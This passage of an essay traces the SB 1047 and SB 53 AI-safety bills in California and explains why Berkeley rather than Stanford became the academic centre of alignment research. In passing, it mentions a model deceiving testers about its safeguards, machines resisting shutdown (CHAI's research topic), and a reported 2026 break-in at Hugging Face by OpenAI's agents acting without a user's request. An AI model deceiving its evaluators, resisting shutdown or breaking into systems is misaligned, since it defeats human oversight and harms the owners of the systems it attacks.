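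Stoica, Gonzalez and Zaharia are the first three signatories of *Open Letter*, the September letter asking the governor to veto the bill. Ganguli added a comment asking him to regulate uses of AI and not to make people afraid to release open models. The page is dated September 16, 2023, which must be a mistake for 2024, since the bill didn't exist in 2023. The letter has 228 entries, with at least four people listed twice. Only nine signatories describe themselves as professors, and most of the others are founders, executives, engineers or investors.

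Lemley, a law professor, had different reasons. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, he said people who feared rogue AI were mostly confusing a system that sounds intelligent with one that is. He doubted that the benefits would justify the costs, and thought regulation should be national or global. The four supporters also preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for a gridlocked Congress to pass them.

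### Would the bill have harmed open models?

Li's description of the kill switch fits the bill's April wording much better than the version before the Assembly when the op-ed appeared. The April definition covered copies in the possession of "a person", which could mean anyone who had downloaded the model. By June, the Assembly committee was telling open-source developers that the models they downloaded would contain no such switch. The June definition still referred to "a covered model" without saying who controlled it, but the final text removed that ambiguity.

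One shutdown provision reached further, and would have required companies running very large computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing to train a covered model. A startup or university renting that much capacity could have lost access in an emergency, but a student running a downloaded model on a few processors would not have been affected.

The stronger objection is that the bill might lead a cautious company to keep its most capable models private. Suppose a developer releases an open model, and a stranger removes its safeguards and uses it to attack a power grid. The developer can't recall the copies. It would not automatically be liable, because a court would ask whether it had taken reasonable care, but it would have to defend its tests and its decision to publish.

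Gonzalez wrote that the bill would "kill open-source development" and that safety research needs open models. Safety research does need them, but the first claim is much too strong. In June 2024, Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND told TIME that the bill would cover no existing system. Researchers could have kept every existing open model, and developers could have released new ones below the threshold without any duties under the bill.

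The effect on larger open models is harder to predict. If a model could help someone attack a power grid, supporters would see its developer's caution as the bill working as intended. If the danger were imaginary, researchers would lose a useful model with no gain in safety. The disagreement about open models is therefore partly about how dangerous they are.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy organization, argued in a comment on the veto letter that companies unsure what "reasonable care" meant would copy one another because that would be their safest defense in court. The bill's final text did tell courts to consider how a developer's safety plan compared with its competitors' plans. But this was one of four factors, and a better plan would have counted in the developer's favor.

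### Universities and small firms

No university group in California was close to spending $100 million on computing for one model. Li acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold, but worried that a future increase in public funding would bring them above it. This worry was more justified under the March version of the bill, which also covered models that performed as well as those above the computing threshold. As training methods improved, a university might have reached that performance for far less money.

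The bill might not have applied to Berkeley even if the university had trained such a model. The final text applied to a "person", which covered individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization". Lawyers could have argued that Berkeley, as a state university, was none of these, but Stanford is private and could not have made that argument.

The bill's rules for computing clusters would not have applied to campus machines either. They covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. Stanford's Marlowe cluster has 248 H100 processors, each of which can do at most about 4 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so the cluster reaches at most about 10^18, a hundredth of the minimum.

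The bill would also have started planning for CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 later called for. Li had been asking for more public investment in AI research, and CalCompute was an attempt to provide some.

Small firms had similar protection, because a startup could adapt a covered model without becoming a regulated developer if it spent no more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Li's own company, World Labs, had raised $230 million, and reaching the main threshold with a single model would have taken more than 40% of that. Compliance is harder for a startup than for Google, as Lemley argued, but few startups would have had to comply. Many more depended on open models from larger companies and would have suffered if those companies had stopped releasing them.

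Li's claim that the bill required developers to foresee every use was also too broad. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied that the bill concerned only a few extreme harms and required reasonable rather than perfect safeguards. Li was right that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes, but legislators were considering roughly 50 AI bills that year, and some of the others addressed more immediate problems.

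### Are forecasts of dangerous abilities unscientific?

In their statement, the researchers criticized both forecasts of AI risk and the assessment of models' "capabilities". In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, opponents in Congress cited a Stanford paper in which Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argue that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities come from the way researchers score them.

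For example, suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right 80% of the time. If errors in the digits are independent, the whole answer is right 0.8^10, or 11%, of the time. If a larger model gets each digit right 95% of the time, this rises to 60%. A test that counts only complete answers therefore shows a sudden new ability, even though accuracy per digit improves steadily.

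This is a good reason to doubt some claims about abilities that appear without warning, but not to oppose testing, because steady improvement is easier to forecast than sudden jumps. The paper also can't rule out real jumps in what matters to people, since an attack on a power grid may need ten steps to go right, just as the answer needs ten correct digits.

The researchers' objection applied most strongly to the March version, which required developers to predict a model's abilities before training it. The final text relied more on tests of the finished model, although developers still had to plan those tests beforehand and judge whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. Tests can show whether a model finds security flaws, as Song's group at Berkeley has since demonstrated, but not how likely somebody is to use that ability to cause $500 million in damage.

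Lawmakers had to decide on the bill with uncertain evidence. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the *International AI Safety Report*'s description of this dilemma, in which early measures might prove unnecessary but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Russell and his co-signers accepted the risk of unnecessary measures, while their opponents accepted the risk of being unprepared.

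### Do research fields or company interests explain the split?

A professor's field probably made some dangers easier to see than others. Russell studies machines that pursue objectives, and CHAI has studied for years why such machines might resist being switched off. Stoica, Gonzalez and Zaharia build software for large-scale computing, much of it open source, so they know how much researchers can do with tools that anyone can change.

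But people in the same field also disagreed. Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton supported the bill, while LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the veto letter.

Several opponents had ties to companies that benefit from open models or lighter regulation. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, had invested in World Labs. Stoica and Zaharia co-founded Databricks, which sells tools for building AI systems and had released an open model. Stoica also co-founded Anyscale, which belongs to the AI Alliance, an association that opposed the bill. Other members include Meta, IBM and UC Berkeley, though the university's membership doesn't mean its professors agreed with the association's position.

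Supporters had interests too. CAIS received money from Open Philanthropy, and Hendrycks advised Elon Musk's company xAI, as Fortune (2024) reported. It is unclear which way the xAI role would have inclined him, because xAI was building large models and could have come under the bill.

None of this shows that anyone took a position for money. Graduate students and postdocs signed the researchers' statement, although most people at that stage have no company to protect. Like the professors who own shares, they need models they can download. Dependence on open models therefore explains more of the academic opposition than investments do. It doesn't explain Lemley's opposition, which rested on doubt about the danger itself.

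Stanford HAI also had an institutional position. Its deputy director, Russell Wald, still opposed the bill after the August amendments, which he said were "more about optics than substance" and did little for academic institutions and open-source developers. Li co-directed the institute, so her statement and Wald's were not independent.

### From the veto to SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he called the bill too broad, asked for a future bill limited to AI used in high-risk settings, and turned to a group of researchers led by Li for advice. Li was one of the bill's best-known critics, so this choice could have ended the argument in the opponents' favor.

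Academics from both universities were already looking for common ground. In 2024, a group that included Song and Stoica of Berkeley and Li, Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford proposed basing AI policy on better evidence. They wanted researchers to study how much risk AI adds beyond what people can already do without it, companies to disclose more, and governments to develop ways of detecting new dangers early. Song, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Stoica, who had asked for the veto, agreed on what to study despite their different views of the danger.

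Li led the governor's working group with the Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organization. Their final report, released on June 17, 2025, recommended a "trust, but verify" approach without endorsing any particular bill. They also wrote that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown since their March draft (Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*). That was closer to Russell's view than opponents of SB 1047 might have expected from a group led by Li.

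Three weeks later, Wiener used the recommendations to expand a smaller bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in late September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and risk assessments, and creates a public channel for reporting failures. For example, if a model gives deceptive answers during testing about how well its safeguards work, and this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, the developer has to report it.

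| Idea | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Catastrophic harm from the largest models | The same |
| Safety plan | Publish it and take reasonable care | Publish it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Attorney general, within 72 hours | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
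| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Liability for harm | Penalties and damages | No new liability |
| Public computing cluster | Planned, without money | Planned, without money |

SB 53 keeps the focus on catastrophe, the safety plans and the incident reports that supporters wanted, but drops the shutdown requirement and the liability that opponents thought would discourage open models. It does not adopt Ganguli's proposal to regulate uses instead of models, although the governor had favored something similar, and it does no more about bias and deepfakes than SB 1047 did.

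Late amendments narrowed SB 53 further. Legislators dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the bill's weakening to industry lobbying. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that the amendments also limited who qualifies for whistleblower protection. SB 1047 would have protected even contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks.

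The narrower bill won broader academic support. Its backers included Russell, Jessica Newman of Berkeley's AI Security Initiative, and Clark Barrett of the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Russell repeated the 2024 letter's comparison that AI companies faced fewer rules than sandwich shops. Some opponents of SB 1047 also supported another 2025 bill, SB 813, which would have made outside testing voluntary (Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*), so they had evidently objected more to compulsion than to testing.

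### SB 53 in practice

SB 53 had its first serious test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the incident and that Wiener called the gap a mistake.

SB 1047 might have covered the break-in at the software platform. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the break-in increased that risk. A report to the attorney general would have come after the attack, so the stronger case for the bill is that its annual audits might have found weak safeguards beforehand.

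By October 2026, New York and Illinois had followed California with laws on safety plans and incident reports for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). How much these laws achieve will depend on enforcement and on what companies choose to put in their plans. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into effect, argues that California's choices will influence AI governance well beyond the state. Its co-authors include Cuéllar, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, and Nada Madkour, who worked on Berkeley's guidance for AI agents.

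California has also returned to one of the ideas it dropped. New laws in 2026 set standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, which the governor's office described as the first in the country (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The standards don't require every covered developer to hire an auditor, as SB 1047 would have, but they would make such a requirement easier to introduce.

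## Why did Berkeley rather than Stanford become the academic center?

Berkeley became the academic center for work on alignment and loss of control mainly because Russell already taught there when a large donor wanted to support a senior professor in the field. Nearby nonprofits then helped the subject grow. Stanford had plenty of money and close ties to the AI industry, but its largest AI institute started with different aims. If AI safety also includes testing, verification and governance, it isn't clear that Berkeley is ahead.

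### Is Berkeley really ahead?

| Measure | Berkeley | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Professors known mainly for alignment or control | Russell, Dragan (on leave) and Steinhardt | No one of Russell's seniority; Barrett and others include it among their subjects |
| Center for the problem | CHAI, since 2016 | SERI, since 2020, which also covers other global risks |
| Best-known research on it | Assistance games and the off-switch game | Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) |
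| Safety nonprofits in the same city | ARC, BERI, FAR AI, MATS, METR, Redwood Research and others | None of these |
| Largest Open Philanthropy grants | $17.7 million for CHAI | About $1.3 million for Liang's group and $1.5 million for SERI |

Papers are the hardest to compare because nobody has counted both universities' work using the same definition of alignment research. A broad definition would include Stanford's DPO, and far more developers use DPO than use Berkeley's assistance games. Berkeley has more people studying how to keep control of advanced AI, but it doesn't necessarily lead in methods that companies have adopted.

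Stanford has a clear lead in measurement. Besides HELM and the Transparency Index, it produces the AI Index, which began in 2017 and is now in its ninth edition, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report*. Some of this work is meant for lawmakers. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises them to ask what a company claims about a model, what it tested, and whether the two match. For example, a high score on science questions doesn't prove that a model can reason well in general.

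Stanford's lead in verification is smaller because Seshia's group at Berkeley also has a long record in formal methods. Stanford's lead in founding companies is doubtful, since its professors helped start Together AI and World Labs, but Berkeley's helped start Databricks, Anyscale and Covariant.

### What happened first?

The earliest Bay Area organization devoted to AI risk, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began closer to Stanford than to Berkeley. Then called the Singularity Institute, it started operating in Silicon Valley in 2005 and held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006. It had moved to Berkeley by 2011.

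| Date | Event | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commissions a panel of AI researchers on the field's long-term future | Elsewhere |
| By 2011 | The future MIRI works from four apartments downtown | Berkeley |
| June 2013 | MIRI moves to an office two blocks from the university | Berkeley |
| 2014 | Russell publishes warnings about advanced AI | Berkeley |
| December 2014 | Horvitz's One Hundred Year Study on AI begins | Stanford |
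| Early 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority | Elsewhere |
| Summer 2016 | Fei-Fei Li proposes what will become HAI | Stanford |
| August 29, 2016 | The university announces CHAI | Berkeley |
| September 1, 2016 | The One Hundred Year Study publishes its first report | Stanford |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy funds safety research by Liang's group | Stanford |
| March 2019 | HAI opens | Stanford |
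| 2020 | SERI begins | Stanford |

HAI opened two and a half years after CHAI, so its aims can't explain why CHAI wasn't at Stanford, though they could explain why Stanford didn't catch up later. The nonprofit came to Berkeley before Russell's 2014 warnings, which came before the grant, but this order doesn't prove that each event caused the next.

Established researchers outside Berkeley also thought about the long term. Bart Selman of Cornell, who co-chaired Horvitz's panel, later became one of CHAI's founding professors. Horvitz took the idea of studying AI's long-term effects to Stanford, so Stanford had a project on the subject 20 months before CHAI opened.

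### The professor and the grant

Russell's presence best explains CHAI's location. Open Philanthropy was looking for a way to support his work rather than choosing between two universities. It knew of no comparable candidate, and had discussed a possible grant with him several times before it made AI risk a priority in 2016.

But Russell had taught at Berkeley for 30 years by then, so his presence alone was not enough. Donors' interest had also changed. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's decision, as skeptical at first that AI belonged alongside pandemics as a catastrophic threat. By September 2016 the foundation had given about $7.5 million for work on AI risk, nearly three-quarters of it in a single grant to CHAI at Berkeley.

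The Open Philanthropy grant explains when the center opened better than why it opened at Berkeley. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, with final proposals due in January 2017. These awards are very competitive, and Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result. If Russell had won one, he might have opened a similar center a year or two later, and it would still have been at Berkeley.

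Open Philanthropy also funded Stanford, though its 2017 grant to Liang was enough for research projects but not for a center. Liang was then an assistant professor, and he would have taken a much bigger career risk than Russell by building a center around a subject that many colleagues still considered science fiction.

### Did the neighbors matter?

MIRI moved near UC Berkeley partly to meet researchers there. MIRI (2013) expected the new office to make it easier to get to know professors and students, and noted that Berkeley ranked first in the world in mathematical logic. This mattered because in 2013, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI began to put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematical research.

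Some contacts did follow. Paul Christiano, then a Berkeley doctoral student, co-wrote a 2014 paper with MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and others on how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate. Critch worked at MIRI before he joined CHAI. MIRI shared its office with the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, and a community of people worried about AI formed around the two organizations.

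It is harder to show that these neighbors led to CHAI. Russell did not need them nearby to learn about their ideas, because the 2009 edition of his textbook already discussed Yudkowsky's work. The 2006 Singularity Summit also brought people with similar concerns to Stanford, but it did not lead to a Stanford center. A one-day event has much less influence than a permanent office, though, and the group had little technical research to offer professors at the time.

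The university also helped attract MIRI, which saw Berkeley's mathematicians as a reason to move closer. After 2016, the university and the nonprofits made each other more useful. A CHAI graduate could join a nonprofit without leaving town, and a new nonprofit could recruit from CHAI. MATS moved from Stanford to Berkeley in 2022 partly so that its fellows could meet the researchers there. The nonprofits therefore explain Berkeley's growth as a center better than they explain its start.

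### Stanford's One Hundred Year Study

About every five years, the One Hundred Year Study (AI100) asks a new panel of experts to assess AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the first panel's report, covers eight parts of life in North American cities, such as transportation, health care and work. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It knew of no machine with lasting goals of its own and did not expect one soon.

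Russell agreed that there was no imminent threat, but objected that the panel's dismissal of people with long-term concerns implied that there was no long-term risk either (gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*). Oren Etzioni, a member of the panel, said the "fearmongering" had no basis in data. The disagreement was partly about time. Experts looking 15 years ahead can reasonably leave out a danger they expect much later, if at all, while Russell wanted to start the research early because it might take decades.

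The report came out three days after Berkeley announced CHAI, but it is poor evidence of what Stanford's own faculty believed or of a disagreement between the two universities. None of the panel's 17 members taught at Stanford at the time, and one of them, AnnaLee Saxenian, was a Berkeley professor. The report does show that Stanford chose to host a broad survey of AI's effects rather than a research center for one problem.

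### What was HAI for?

HAI is better evidence of Stanford's priorities, because its own professors designed it. In Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy, who was then Stanford's provost, trace the idea to a conversation they had in the summer of 2016. Li told him that the people building AI came from too few backgrounds, mostly mathematics, computer science and engineering, and included very few women. She wanted philosophers, historians and social scientists to influence the technology.

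Under the institute's three principles, which match its initials, researchers should study AI's *human* impact and let it guide development, build applications that *augment* people rather than replace them, and develop *intelligence* as subtle as a person's. Li and Etchemendy hoped that AI would help with disease, education and poverty, and feared that it would worsen inequality and bias.

HAI had already funded about 50 projects when it opened. Li and Etchemendy gave 11 examples, including work on intensive care, refugee resettlement, the future of work and bias in algorithms. None is about losing control of AI, though the closest is research on machine learning methods that are more robust and easier to interpret.

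Li and Russell both thought engineers were leaving something important about people out of AI. Li wanted to involve people from other fields, while Russell wanted to change the mathematical objective that engineers give a machine. One institute could have done both, but Stanford had nobody of Russell's standing to argue for changing the objective.

Stanford could have afforded an alignment center. In its first five years HAI put more than $40 million into research by over 300 Stanford scholars (Stanford HAI), which is more than twice what Open Philanthropy has given CHAI since 2016. Even a tenth of that sum would have paid for a small center. HAI's leaders instead spread the money across the university, at an average of about $130,000 per scholar, which suited an institute meant to involve every discipline.

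### Did startups draw Stanford's talent away?

HAI had close ties to industry from the start. SiliconANGLE's *Stanford launches ambitious new AI institute co-led by former Google exec* (2019) reports that Li had recently returned from a senior post at Google and that many of the biggest names in technology backed the institute. Bill Gates, Reid Hoffman and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke at its launch, and HAI planned to work closely with companies in technology, finance, health care and manufacturing (HIT Consultant, 2019). People who might have worked on alignment at Stanford could easily have started or joined companies instead.

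There is little evidence that the pull of industry made the difference. The chart of OpenAI employees' universities puts Stanford first, but Berkeley comes second, and Berkeley's professors also start companies and work for them. Someone who leaves for a startup is a loss to alignment research only if they would otherwise have done it. Better evidence would be examples of Stanford researchers who gave up alignment work to start a business, or professors who turned down a safety grant because a company offered more.

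Industry ties could also have affected which subjects seemed worth studying. A company that sponsors an institute may care more about whether a model is accurate in a hospital than about whether a future model will resist being shut down. But Li and Etchemendy's concern with bias, jobs and inequality was unlikely to please technology companies, and they criticized such companies for violating people's privacy and releasing products without proper safety tests.

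### The person or the place?

Russell, Steinhardt and Dorsa Sadigh all earned a doctorate at one of the two universities and became professors at the other. If the university mattered most, their research should have changed when they moved.

Russell finished his PhD at Stanford in 1986 and went straight to Berkeley, where he worked on other problems for decades before founding CHAI. His interest in AI safety doesn't seem to have come from either university. If Stanford had hired him in 1986 and he had developed the same concerns, the center would probably have opened there.

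Steinhardt was still a Stanford doctoral student when he helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, so Stanford was training at least one important safety researcher before CHAI existed. He became a Berkeley professor in 2019 and has since trained safety researchers there, including some who went to Anthropic. CHAI may have made Berkeley more attractive to him, but a simpler possible explanation for his leaving Stanford is that departments often avoid hiring their own recent graduates.

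As a Berkeley doctoral student, Sadigh worked with Dragan and Seshia on robots that learn what people want by asking them to choose between two options. She has continued this kind of research at Stanford, so it did not depend on being at Berkeley. But no alignment center or group of nonprofits formed around her, perhaps because she works mainly on robots and arrived at Stanford when CHAI already had funding and a reputation.

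All three cases suggest that people largely choose their own subjects, and that their location affects how many others join them. Three careers can't prove this, especially since all three people were unusually free to choose. A student who needs an adviser and a grant depends far more on what the university already offers.

### What could have made Stanford the center?

The outcome might most easily have been different if Stanford had had a tenured computer scientist who, by 2015, was already warning publicly about loss of control and wanted to run a center. Open Philanthropy could then have split its money between the two universities or started at Stanford. A grant without such a professor would probably not have been enough. The foundation later paid to launch SERI at Stanford, but no computer science professor led it, so the program couldn't supervise many computer science students by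 itself.

Stanford might also have caught up if HAI had made control of advanced AI one of its main subjects in 2019. MATS, which began at SERI, could then have had a stronger reason to stay. Berkeley would still have been several years ahead, but HAI's budget was large enough to hire people and pay for their students.

### Is the gap narrowing in 2026?

Interest at Stanford has grown. Ganguli and the political scientist Rob Reich helped plan HAI, and in September 2026 they sat on its panel about slowing AI. The panelists discussed whether a "kill switch" would work, a question CHAI has studied since 2016 (Stanford HAI). Stanford's safety center and some of its courses have also taken up alignment.

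AI100 has moved in the same direction. Its third report, from November 2026, concludes that risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging (Smith, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, 2026). The panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, gave a talk at Stanford that month on why experts in 2021 had underestimated how far AI would advance (Stanford HAI, *AI100*, 2026). As in 2016, though, the report reflects the views of an international panel more than those of Stanford's professors.

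Stanford has not yet matched this interest with people and money. Seven of the 16 speakers at SERI's 2026 symposium worked at Stanford, but the only speaker from a computer science department was Berkeley's Russell (CISAC). In November HAI awarded $3.5 million to seven research teams for work in medicine, science, law and education (Stanford HAI). Some of these projects may involve safety, but HAI did not present it as a main theme.

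The gap could also narrow if Berkeley weakens. Dragan and Abbeel are working in industry, Open Philanthropy's second large grant to CHAI was due to end around 2026, and Russell is in his sixties. Berkeley has younger professors who work on safety, such as Steinhardt, but he also runs a nonprofit in San Francisco. A new director of CHAI would need to attract donors and students without the reputation Russell gained from co-writing the standard AI textbook.
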